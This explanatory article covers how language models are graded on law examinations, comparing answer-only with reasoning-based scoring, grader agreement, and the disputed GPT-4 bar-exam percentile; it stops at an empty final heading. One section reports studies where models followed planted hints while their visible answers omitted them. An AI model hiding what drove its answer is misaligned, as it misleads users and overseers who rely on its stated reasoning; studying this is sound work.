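# Grading language models on law examinations: scoring the answer and scoring the reasoning

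## What does a law examination ask for, and what are the two ways of scoring it?

Law examinations test whether a candidate can apply legal rules to a set of facts. Universities use them to grade students, and licensing bodies use them to decide who may practice. Researchers now also give them to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to measure how well the models reason about law. A fixed set of questions for comparing models is called a benchmark.

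There are two ways to score answers to a law examination, and they can give opposite results for the same script. Outcome-based assessment checks only whether the final answer is correct, which means the right letter on a multiple-choice question or the right result in a dispute. Process-based assessment scores the written steps of legal argument that lead to the final answer, and may also score the answer.

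### The formats

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which develops licensing tests for US lawyers, publishes sample questions from its Multistate Bar Examination (MBE). In one question from NCBE's *MBE Sample Test Questions* (2016), a sporting goods shop orders 1,200 posters of a professional golfer. The publisher accidentally reverses the image, so the right-handed player appears left-handed. The mistake has no provable significant effect on how well the posters work, but the shop's managers think they look worse than in the catalog. The candidate must decide whether the shop may reject them. Two of the four options are "no" and two are "yes", each with a reason. The correct answer is C, which is "yes" because the posters do not conform to the contract. Option D is also "yes", but it relies on a warranty unrelated to the problem,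 and a candidate who picks it gets no credit. A well-made multiple-choice question therefore tests a little of the reasoning as well as the result, although the candidate only has to recognize the right reason, not produce it.

Essay questions give the candidate a story and no list of options. In Monterey College of Law's *Contracts Final Examination* (2023), a buyer asks for a firm annual price on fuel oil. In December 2020, the seller offers in writing to supply whatever the buyer orders in the coming year at a fixed price per gallon, and promises not to withdraw the offer during that year. Two days later the buyer writes to accept. A good candidate sees that the promise raises a separate question about whether it binds a seller who later wants to back out. Finding the legal questions that a set of facts raises is called issue spotting, and essay instructions are often deliberately broad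 to test it. Monterey College of Law's *Contracts Midterm Examination* (2022) describes an exchange of letters about a sale of fish and tells candidates only to analyze the issues and advise the disappointed buyer. The Ohio Board of Bar Examiners' *July 2022 Ohio Bar Examination* (2023) allowed candidates only three hours for six essays.

Other examinations require the kind of document a lawyer or judge would draft at work. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, discusses the examination for Poland's public-procurement appeals board, in which candidates write a judgment. The US equivalent is the performance task, in which candidates receive a file of case documents and a small library of legal sources, and have about an hour to work through them and write.

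NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025) governs the new US bar examination, in use since July 2026. It assigns 49 percent of the score to standalone multiple-choice questions, 21 percent to sets of shorter questions built on a common scenario, and 30 percent to performance tasks. A longer piece of writing earns between 0 and 24 points, with partial credit.

German law students write a case solution (*Falllösung*), working through every legal question raised by a set of facts in a prescribed style. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, built a benchmark of German law largely from such cases. They took 581 from a journal for law students, each with an expert's solution, and wrote another 15 themselves. Examiners mark on a scale from 0 to 18, which the German justice ministry's grading ordinance (BMJ, *Verordnung über eine Noten- und Punkteskala*) divides into seven named grades.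 The top grade starts at 16 points. The lowest pass, *ausreichend* (sufficient), covers 4 to 6 points and describes work that still meets average requirements despite its defects. About 30 percent of candidates fail the first state examination, according to Nagl and colleagues.

### The order of a legal answer

Written answers follow a conventional order of issue, rule, application and conclusion, which US law schools teach as IRAC.

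On 1 June a seller posts an offer that does not rule out a reply by post. On 2 June the seller posts a withdrawal, which arrives on 4 June. On 3 June the buyer, who does not know about the withdrawal, posts an acceptance, which arrives on 6 June. Is there a contract?

Under the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries, an acceptance by post counts from the moment of posting, but a withdrawal counts only once it reaches the other side. The first rule goes back to the English case of *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), and an English court applied the second in *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* (1880). So the buyer accepted on 3 June, the withdrawal arrived a day too late, and a contract exists.

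German case solutions have a similar four-part scheme. The table sets the two schemes side by side and fills them in for the letters.

| US term | German term | In the case of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | *Obersatz* | Did the buyer accept before the withdrawal took effect? |
| Rule | *Definition* | Acceptance by post counts on posting; withdrawal counts on receipt. |
| Application | *Subsumtion* | The buyer posted the acceptance on 3 June. The withdrawal arrived on 4 June. |
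| Conclusion | *Ergebnis* | The acceptance came first, so there is a contract. |

The match is approximate because a German student takes the rule from a code and breaks it into elements, whereas a common-law student often has to derive it from earlier decisions. German students also write in the *Gutachtenstil*, or opinion style, which puts the conclusion after the reasoning, while German judges put the conclusion first in their decisions.

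Application, which German lawyers call subsumption, means matching the facts to the requirements of the rule. It is the easiest step to leave out without anyone noticing. "Acceptance by post counts on posting, therefore there is a contract" reads smoothly but contains no date. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent prose can hide a missing subsumption step in this way. This is also why German examiners mark the whole written solution, using a scheme that gives credit for how a candidate ties each element of the rule to the facts.

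### Reference answers, rubrics and LLM judges

An answer key is enough to grade the golf posters question, but no key can list every acceptable answer to an open-ended question, which candidates answer in free prose. Two good candidates may discuss the issues in a different order, cite different authorities, or even reach different results where the law is unsettled. Examiners, the human legal experts who grade the answers, therefore use other aids.

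A grader can compare each script with a reference answer, which is the model solution written by the examiner or professor. A grader can also use a rubric, a list of criteria with points or levels that the examiner fixes before grading. Some rubrics apply the same general criteria, such as structure or use of authority, to every question, while task-specific rubrics are written for a single question. For a question about a contract made by letter, a task-specific rubric might include points for stating when a posted acceptance takes effect. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) supplies uniform, detailed rubrics for its written questions and has two graders mark each response.

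An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers. The researcher gives it the question, the answer, usually a reference answer or a rubric or both, and instructions on how to award marks. The judge in *BenGER*, for instance, compares each case solution with the expert's and scores it on ten general criteria, including the correctness of the result, the completeness of the issues and the quality of the subsumption. A program then converts the total to the 18-point scale. An LLM judge can be used for either kind of assessment, because a researcher can tell the same model to look only at the last line of an answer or to read every step.

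### When the two kinds of scoring disagree

Suppose two candidates answer the question about the letters.

Answer P says there is a contract because nobody can ever withdraw an offer. The result is right but the reason is wrong, since at common law a seller can normally withdraw an offer at any time before the buyer accepts.

Answer Q concludes that there is no contract. It identifies the issue, states correctly that the outcome depends on which letter took effect first and that a withdrawal takes effect on arrival, and sets out the dates carefully. But it wrongly assumes that an acceptance also takes effect on arrival, so that the withdrawal of 4 June comes before the acceptance of 6 June. This is its only error of law, and the rest of the argument follows from it.

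Outcome-based assessment passes P and fails Q. Most law teachers would rank Q above P, because Q shows nearly all of the work the question was meant to test and P shows almost none. How many points each deserves depends on the rubric.

A small change to the facts shows that this is more than a matter of taste. If the buyer instead posts the acceptance on 5 June, a day after the withdrawal arrived, there is no contract. P, who thinks offers are irrevocable, still says there is one, while Q correctly says there is none. Moving one date by two days has swapped the candidates' scores, although their understanding of the law has not changed.

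Multiple-choice questions can reveal P's faulty reasoning if each option pairs a result with a reason, as in the question about the posters. P will choose "yes, because an offer cannot be withdrawn" and lose the mark. A benchmark that records only "contract" or "no contract" would miss this error.

The two terms come from research on training language models to do mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained some models on grade-school problems with feedback only on the final number, and others on the individual steps of a solution. In one comparison the two approaches gave almost the same share of wrong final answers, 23.5 and 22.3 percent. Among solutions that reached the right number, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8 percent of those from the outcome-trained model, against 11.4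 percent for the model that had learned from worked solutions. The annotators often disagreed with one another, so the size of that gap is uncertain. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the comparison on harder, competition-style mathematics and found that feedback on each step produced clearly more reliable graders of solutions. They also pointed out that checking only the final answer misgrades a solution that reaches it by bad reasoning, as answer P illustrates.

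Both papers were about feedback during training, but their terms are now also used in testing. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) uses them for two ways of evaluating a model. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Swiss law examinations, applies them to law and uses both kinds of scoring.

Process-based assessment changed when it moved from mathematics to law. A mathematical solution fails if one step is false. Lightman and colleagues therefore scored a solution by multiplying together the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so a single bad step brings the whole score towards zero. Xiao and Zhu likewise count an answer as correct only if both the intermediate logic and the conclusion are sound. P and Q both fail by that standard. A law examiner instead adds up credit for the good parts of an answer, even when other parts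 are wrong. Process-based assessment of a law examination nearly always means this kind of partial-credit scoring.

### The written argument and the model's own reasoning

"Process" has a second meaning in research on language models. Many current models generate a long working text, often called thinking tokens, before they produce the answer that the user sees. The computation that produces this text happens in the network and is not in words. AI researchers call a model's reasoning "faithful" if the text reflects what determined the output. A law examiner, by contrast, judges whether the argument on the page is good law.

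A model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it gives. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews some of the early tests of this. In one, researchers added a hint at a wrong answer to the question, and models followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. In another, researchers inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning to see whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the answer had probably not depended on the reasoning.

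In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared models' thinking text with their visible answers. He gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions from general tests of knowledge and science, along with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. In 55.4 percent of those cases, the thinking text contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8 percent, neither text did. These percentages do not carry over to law examinations, because the answers were not legal essays and the keyword search Young used misses paraphrases. They do show that an explanation written for the reader can leave out something that influenced the result.

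The written argument is still worth grading. Examiners can't see what a student is thinking either, and a student who guesses the result first and then constructs a sound argument for it gets full marks. A high mark doesn't establish that the model would reason the same way about the next case, but researchers can test that separately. *Position* (2026) describes one method, which is to change the factor in the question that the model's reasoning identifies as decisive and check whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if the model's stated reason for finding a contract in the letters case is that the buyer posted the acceptance before the withdrawal arrived, its answer should switch to "no contract" when the posting date moves to 5 June.

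### Measuring agreement between graders

When grading involves judgment, the grades depend on the grader's reliability, so studies have two or more graders mark the same scripts and calculate how far they agree. Four measures of agreement are common, and they do not all capture the same thing.

Suppose an examiner marks five German case solutions, and a second grader, human or machine, gives every one of them exactly three points more.

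| Script | Examiner | Second grader | Examiner's result | Second grader's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | fail | pass |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | fail | pass |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | pass | pass |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | pass | pass |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | pass | pass |

**Correlation**, usually Pearson's *r*, measures how closely two sets of grades follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Adding the same number to every grade does not change *r*. Here *r* is exactly 1, although the second grader passed both of the scripts that the examiner failed. Nagl makes the same point about a constant error of three points, which does not affect a ranking but can determine whether a script passes.

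**Kappa** measures how often graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). The two graders agree on pass or fail for three of the five scripts, so observed agreement is 0.6. But the second grader passes everyone, and someone who did that without reading the scripts would agree with the examiner just as often. Chance agreement is therefore also 0.6, and kappa is 0. Weighted kappa adapts the measure to a scale with many grades by penalizing large disagreements more than small ones. The usual quadratic weights square the gap, so a four-point difference is penalized sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. On the full 18-point scale, the two graders' quadratic weighted kappa is 0.75.

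The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from real differences between scripts rather than differences between graders. One version counts a grader's general leniency as error and gives 0.79 here, while another ignores leniency and gives 1. Readers therefore need to know which version a study reports, and whether the figure describes one grader or the average of several. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grade and 0.96 for the average of all 17. The second figure follows from the first by a standard formula for averaging, 17 × 0.58 ÷ (1 + 16 × 0.58). It is higher because individual quirks cancel out in a large panel, not because the professors agreed well.

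**Krippendorff's alpha** compares the graders' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the grades were shuffled at random among the scripts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling would produce. It works with any number of graders and with missing grades, as when each examiner has marked only some of the scripts. For the five scripts, again using squared differences between grades, alpha is 0.74.

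The three extra points lower weighted kappa, the stricter ICC and alpha, but each is still about 0.75 for a grader who failed nobody. Only the comparison of passes and fails reveals this problem, so a study must also report that comparison to show that an automatic grader could decide who passes.

Different measures of agreement between graders can give quite different values for the same grades. Fan and colleagues had three legal experts independently score the same 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The experts' average correlation was 0.70 and their average weighted kappa was 0.49, and two experts typically differed by just under two points. Comparing a correlation from one study with a kappa from another therefore cannot show which pair of graders agreed more.

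## What do scores on the final answer alone show?

Outcome-based assessment needs only an answer key, and researchers used it to test language models on law within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The best-known early result, GPT-4 passing the US bar examination, combined a multiple-choice score with the scores two people gave its essays.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 sit the examinations

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), Michael Bommarito and Daniel Katz gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a full practice version of the MBE, the multiple-choice part of the US bar examination. With the best settings, the model got 50.3 percent of the questions right, about twice the score expected from guessing among four options.

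A month later, *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) reported ChatGPT's results on four final examinations at the University of Minnesota. One of the four authors generated the answers, and the other three graded the written ones blind, mixed in with real students' scripts. ChatGPT passed every course with an average grade of C+, but it ranked 36th of 40 students in constitutional law, 18th of 19 in employee benefits, 66th of 67 in taxation and last of 75 in torts.

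The model answered 51 of the 95 multiple-choice questions correctly. Its scores ranged from 21 of 25 in constitutional law to 24 of 60 in taxation. On the taxation questions that needed arithmetic, it did no better than chance. On average, it beat about 7 percent of the students on multiple choice and about 17 percent on the essays. In one constitutional law essay, it clearly identified only one of the five issues.

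OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Katz, Bommarito and colleagues immediately reported that it had passed the bar exam. The published version of their report is *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). They tested GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which most US states had adopted by then. Of the exam's 400 points, 200 are for the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), 120 for six essays and 80 for two performance tasks.

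GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the MBE questions correctly, while human users of the examiners' practice platform averaged 68 percent. It averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both kinds of written question. Katz and colleagues converted these results into 157 points for the MBE and 84 and 56 for the two written parts, a total of 297. States set the passing score between 260 and 273.

Two of the authors, a law professor and a practicing attorney, graded the written answers together, comparing them with "representative good answers", real candidates' answers that state bars publish as examples. They also gave GPT-4 each essay question one part at a time, because it wrote in more detail that way.

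### How GPT-4's percentile fell from the 90th to the 62nd

OpenAI's announcement put GPT-4 "around the top 10% of test takers", and the press repeated this widely. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the figure. NCBE publishes no percentiles for the UBE, and OpenAI's technical report gives no method for calculating one. The only trace he found was a footnote in an early draft by Katz's team, which used a chart from a recent examination to place GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile.

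Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar examination. On its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the examination in February failed it the previous July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. On the July 2018 chart, GPT-4's score is only at about the 68th percentile. (Martínez used OpenAI's figure of 298, one point above the published total.)

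July candidates also include repeaters, so Martínez estimated a third figure for first-timers alone. No chart exists for them, and he had to build a distribution:

1. First-timers average 143.8 points on the MBE. Examiners rescale the written half to roughly the same mean and spread as the MBE, so he assumed 143.8 for that half too, which gives 287.6 in total.
2. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. To find its spread, he took New York's passing score and the share of first-timers who fail. If *x* is the passing score, μ the mean and *z* the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to this share, the standard deviation is (*x* − μ) ÷ *z*. His results imply a value of about 35 points.
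3. GPT-4's 298 points are 10.4 above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations. About 62 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point.

For people who passed, he removed everyone scoring below 270 from the same curve, or below 135 when he looked at either half of the examination alone.

| GPT-4 compared with | Overall | Multiple choice | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois chart) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
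| July candidates (Illinois chart) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract of Martínez's paper gives the bottom-left figure as 48th, but his table gives 45th, which matches the arithmetic. About 31 percent of first-timers score below 270, and (62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) is 45 percent.

All four rows assume the essay score is right, which Martínez also doubted. Official graders use a detailed point sheet for each question, train for the task, and first practice on 30 common scripts until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues reported no rubric and no such training, and they knew at first which answers came from the model. Nobody knows what marks the "good answers" received either. The conversion to points is another weakness, because the 140 points for written work are 4.2 sixths of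 200, whereas examiners rescale the written marks to the MBE. Martínez calculates that if the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers on the written half.

According to VnExpress, in *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. They have a good case that GPT-4 passed. It scored 157 points on the MBE, so it needed only 113 of the 200 written points to reach 270. By their conversion, that requires an average mark of 3.4 out of 6, and they gave it 4.2. They also say that they marked conservatively and that peers who saw samples gave equal or higher marks, and they published every answer for others to grade. Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to turn the pass into a fail.

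They could also object to the last row of the table, because it compares only people who passed, and someone who barely passes can rank at the bottom of that group and still be fit to practice. But "the top 10%" remains wrong as a description of GPT-4 against ordinary candidates. Its overall rank of 62nd also doesn't show the gap of 37 percentile points between its multiple-choice and written results.

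### Multiple-choice results in 2026

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but developers still test models on the MBE. *Thomson* (2026), for example, includes 608 MBE questions in a set of evaluations. The newest results for leading models on a full practice examination come from Descrybe (2026), a company that sells legal AI. It reported in March that ChatGPT 5.2 answered 187 of 200 questions correctly (93.5 percent), Gemini 3 Pro 184 (92.0 percent) and Claude Opus 4.5 177 (88.5 percent). Descrybe's own product answered all 200 correctly, but the company had an obvious interest in that result. The figures for its competitors are more believable because Descrybe had little reason to inflate their scores, though it also had no strong reason to get the best performance from their models.

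Independent researchers have tested recent models on other countries' law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 305 four-option questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5 percent correctly, and the weakest model, Command R, answered 57.7 percent correctly. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 scored above 85 percent. The models did best on labor law, with a mean of 81 percent, and worst on procedural and administrative law, at 71 percent.

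An average score can hide large differences between subjects. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model for Japanese law that looks up statutes while answering. It scored 129 of 175 points on the multiple-choice part of the 2024 Japanese bar examination, while the older general models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reportedly scored about 115 to 118. Over the 2024 and 2026 papers, it earned 87 percent of the points in civil law but only 49 percent in constitutional law. On the 2026 paper, it scored 22 of 50 points in constitutional law, just above the 20 a candidate needs in that subject to avoid failing regardless of the total.

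Scores near the top no longer distinguish models well. In Descrybe's test, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by three questions, but the sampling error of a score around 93 percent on 200 questions is nearly two percentage points, or almost four questions. Top scores are also close together on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard of short-answer legal tasks that are not examination questions. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56 percent, Gemini 4 Argon had 88.30 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, was less than two points behind the leader.

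### The same questions with more options

Lengthening the list of options can make a multiple-choice test harder. Fan and colleagues tried this with 385 questions from *LEXAM*, their benchmark of Swiss law examinations. Each question gives some facts and five statements, and the candidate must decide which statements are correct. Each option is a combination, such as "statements i and iv". The researchers kept the facts and statements the same and offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations, with one right and the others drawn at random from all the wrong combinations.

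All seven models, from 2024 and 2025, scored much lower on the longer lists of options. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 68.6 percent with four options to 35.6 percent with 32.

Some of that fall is due to guessing. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ *n* with *n* options. Solving for *k* gives a corrected score of (score − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*). For Gemini-2.5-Pro, this is (0.686 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 58.1 percent, with four options and 33.5 percent with 32. The correction therefore reduces the fall from 33 points to about 25.

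The rest has to do with how the questions work. Five true-or-false statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so a list of 32 options contains all of them. The model can no longer use the list to rule anything out, and has to judge all five statements correctly. If it gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it answers the whole question correctly with probability *p*⁵. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 35.6 percent corresponds to a *p* of about 81 percent, and DeepSeek-V3's 16.0 percent to about 69 percent.

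| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options | 4 options, corrected | 32 options, corrected | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 58.1 | 33.5 | 81 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 47.9 | 30.9 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 26.3 | 44.0 | 23.9 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5 | 44.1 | 36.9 | 24.9 | 43.4 | 22.5 | 76 |
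| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 74 |
| o3-mini | 50.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 33.4 | 14.3 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 44.8 | 13.3 | 69 |

*All figures are percentages. The first four columns of scores come from Fan and colleagues, and the last three are calculated from them.*

A model with a constant ability to judge statements would show much the same fall in scores as the list of answers grew longer. The fall therefore need not come from guessing and reliance on misleading cues, the explanation given by Fan and colleagues, who warn that ordinary multiple-choice tests may overstate models' ability. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 81 percent of the time and picks the listed combination closest to its judgments, choosing at random between ties. If it misjudges one statement, the combination matching its judgments is always on the list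 of 32, so it picks the wrong answer. On a list of four, that combination is missing nine times out of ten, and the right answer is often the closest one left. Such a model would score about 71, 56, 44 and 36 percent on the four lists, close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's actual scores of 69, 52, 45 and 36 percent.

The calculation fits DeepSeek-V3 less well. At 69 percent per statement, it should score about 52 percent with four options, but it scored 59 percent, so the longest list does seem to have lowered its score more than expected.

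The figures per statement hold only if mistakes are independent. They probably cluster, because someone who misreads the facts will get several statements wrong at once. If so, the true accuracy per statement is lower than the table suggests, because the same number of mistakes affects fewer questions when they cluster.

Whether 81 or 36 percent is the fairer figure depends on what the examination rewards. Some questions in the Japanese bar examination require a candidate to judge every statement in a group correctly, and *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) criticizes earlier work for splitting them into separate true-or-false items. A model that judges four statements in five correctly would score 80 percent on the separate items but get most of the original questions wrong.

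Newer models do better, but they still get many *LEXAM* questions wrong. On its main set of 16-option questions, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5 percent, Claude-4.6-Sonnet 52.4 percent and third-placed Qwen3.5-plus 43.8 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude-4.6-Sonnet date from the winter of 2025–26, and several stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.2 scored 41 points lower on *LEXAM* than Descrybe reported for ChatGPT 5.2 on the MBE. The number of options explains part of that difference. The *LEXAM* questions also cover Swiss law and are often in German, and both lowered scores within *LEXAM*.

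Scores also vary with how a question is worded. Every model did worse on questions that asked which statements were *incorrect*, and small models fell to about chance. Surprisingly, the drop was especially large for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both kinds of question require the same legal knowledge, so some of the lost marks may reflect a failure to follow the instruction. But Fan and colleagues compared different questions rather than two wordings of the same question, so the negative questions may simply have been harder.

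### Repeatable scores and familiar questions

The main advantage of scoring only the answer is that other people can check the result. Martínez repeated the MBE part of the GPT-4 experiment over 50 runs and got 75.6 percent, close to the original 75.7. He could not check the essay marks in the same way, because they depended on the judgment of two people. A program can also mark thousands of answers for almost nothing, and long answers or elegant prose earn no extra marks.

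The score still depends on how the researcher prompts the model. When Martínez asked GPT-4 only to answer the questions, it got 70.9 percent right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, the same model got 79.5 percent right, which raised its multiple-choice result from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers.

A more serious problem is that the model may have seen the questions during training. Katz and colleagues asked OpenAI to check, and OpenAI reported that the test questions were not in GPT-4's training data. Outsiders could not verify this because OpenAI disclosed no details of how it built that data, as *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out. The risk has grown since then. Descrybe used NCBE's complete practice examination, a commercial product with the same name as the one Katz and colleagues had used three years earlier, and conceded that it could not rule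 out that any of the systems, including its own, had seen the questions. The rise from 75.7 percent for GPT-4 to 93.5 percent for ChatGPT 5.2 may therefore come partly from memory of the questions and partly from better legal ability.

New questions avoid this problem, at least for models trained before the examination took place. That is a reason to give more weight to results on a 2026 examination, such as Japan's, than to another run of an old MBE. The MBE is also being phased out. NCBE (2026) reported that 44,472 people took it in July 2026, while ten jurisdictions had switched to its successor.

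New questions and longer lists of options still don't show how a model reached its answer. Nagl therefore rates closed formats well for reliability and cost, but poorly for validity, for giving reasons, and for crediting defensible solutions that differ from the reference answer.

### Multiple-choice scores and written work

In early results, multiple-choice scores did not reliably predict written ones, which makes the limits of answer-only scoring more important. ChatGPT ranked higher among Minnesota students on essays than on multiple choice, while GPT-4 ranked much lower on the written half of the bar examination than on the MBE. Different graders and different groups of candidates may explain part of this reversal. In Taiwan, *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found much larger differences between models on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, so models with similar multiple-choice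 scores may differ widely on open-ended questions.

Students who used GPT-4 showed a similar split. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared the results of 48 law students in two courses, who took one examination unaided and then another with GPT-4. With GPT-4, their multiple-choice results rose by 29 percentile points (percentage points according to JD Journal, 2023), but their essay results did not improve significantly.

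The weakest students gained most, and the best did worse with GPT-4 than without it. Part of that pattern would appear without any AI, because people who do unusually badly on one examination tend to do better on the next, and people who do unusually well tend to do worse. Multiple-choice results improved and essay results did not, which this tendency does not explain. A more likely reason is that a student can copy a letter from the model, but must still select, organize and apply what it provides to write an essay. GPT-4 alone, with the best prompts, outperformed the average student who had its help.

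Later experiments used random assignment, which addresses the problem of comparing a first examination with a second. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave students realistic legal tasks and found that GPT-4 helped the students work much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools seem to help more with written work. *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, a Law360 article, reported on a trial with about 100 Minnesota students in which AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent. Midwest Frontier AI describes one task in which students had up to 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a memo, and one group could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups then answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or notes. The questions measured what the students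 had understood from writing the memo, so it does not matter whether they were in a model's training data.

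## What if the answer is right and the reasoning is not?

Under an answer key, a candidate who reaches the right result gets full marks, even after guessing, applying the wrong rule or relying on an irrelevant statute. Most law examiners would not give full marks, but they disagree about how much credit a right result deserves when the reasoning is wrong. In an experiment with Thai bar examiners, one expert gave an answer 1 point out of 10 and another gave the same answer 8.

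### Why examiners grade the reasoning

A lawyer has to give the court a rule and a reason why it covers the facts, since both sides will say that their client should win. Law examinations test for this. The State Bar of California's *Exam Content Instructions by Question Type* states that an essay answer containing only conclusions will earn "little or no credit". German examiners must themselves give candidates the essential reasons for a grade, as Nagl explains, and they may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong just because it differs from their own.

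A right result reached by a wrong rule also doesn't reliably predict a right result in the next case. For example, Answer P in the case of the letters was right, but it became wrong when one date changed.

How much this matters depends on how often models reach the right result through bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of mathematics, suggests that this can happen very often. Models answered 117 of 146 olympiad-level problems correctly, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only about half of those answers. On one set of 31 problems, the models got 13 right, none with a sound argument.

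*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports almost no right answers with wrong reasoning on a more standard set of mathematics problems, though a language model did the checking there. It found many when models chose the better of two responses and explained their choice. Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in mathematics because so many answers are possible, but a blind guess between two options is right half the time.

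Legal disputes often come down to two options, such as contract or no contract. *BenGER* includes 531 short questions on German law with a yes-or-no decision, and the 12 models that Nagl and colleagues tested got between 69 and 83 percent of the decisions right. A model that guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer would get 45 percent of its right answers by luck if it scored 69 percent, and 20 percent if it scored 83 percent.

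Nagl and colleagues' own error analysis is more reassuring. In all their material, the quality of a model's subsumption was closely linked to the correctness of its result, and mismatches were rare. If that holds generally, scoring the result alone would usually be enough to judge the reasoning correctly too. But the same LLM judge scored both and was given the expert's solution. A judge that marked arguments down because their conclusions were wrong would produce the same pattern.

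### Objections and replies

The simplest objection to scoring the reasoning is that clients pay for results. A taxpayer has no use for a well-argued tax return with the wrong amount on it. Where someone can check the result independently, scoring only the result makes sense. But many questions reach a lawyer before there is any result, and the lawyer's argument helps to produce one. Where the law is unsettled, the "correct" result in an examination may be only the examiner's opinion.

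Graders may also reward writing that merely looks like good legal analysis. According to Nagl, human grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models judged answers to questions about images, and adding a plausible explanation shifted their verdicts even though the answer stayed the same.

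Automatic graders are particularly bad at spotting a faulty argument for a right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four, three of them built to check reasoning step by step. They recognized faulty reasoning 70 to 94 percent of the time when it led to a wrong answer, but only 42 to 68 percent of the time when the answer was right. They did worst when a step was missing, catching 18 to 49 percent of those cases. In a legal answer, the missing step is often the subsumption.

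An answer key catches none of these arguments, but whether a weak grader of reasoning would do better overall depends on how common bad reasoning is, because the same graders also rejected 10 to 21 percent of sound arguments. If 50 of 100 right answers had faulty reasoning, the graders would catch 21 to 34 of them and wrongly reject 5 to 10 of the others. If only five were faulty, they would catch two or three and wrongly reject 10 to 20. The figures come from outside law, but the arithmetic applies to any imperfect grader. Grading the reasoning can make scores less accurate if mismatches are as rare as Nagl and colleagues found.

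Scoring the reasoning is also hard. According to Xiao and Zhu, most research still scores only the outcome because reference data for individual steps is scarce and nobody can list every valid route to an answer.

Finally, a model may settle on an answer before it writes its argument. Xiao and Zhu describe how the decision may already have formed inside the network by the first few words of the written reasoning. This limits what we can predict from a grade about the next case, but it does not make the argument legally unsound. Judges also sometimes reach a view before they write their reasons, and appeal courts still review those reasons.

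### Right answers with the wrong statute

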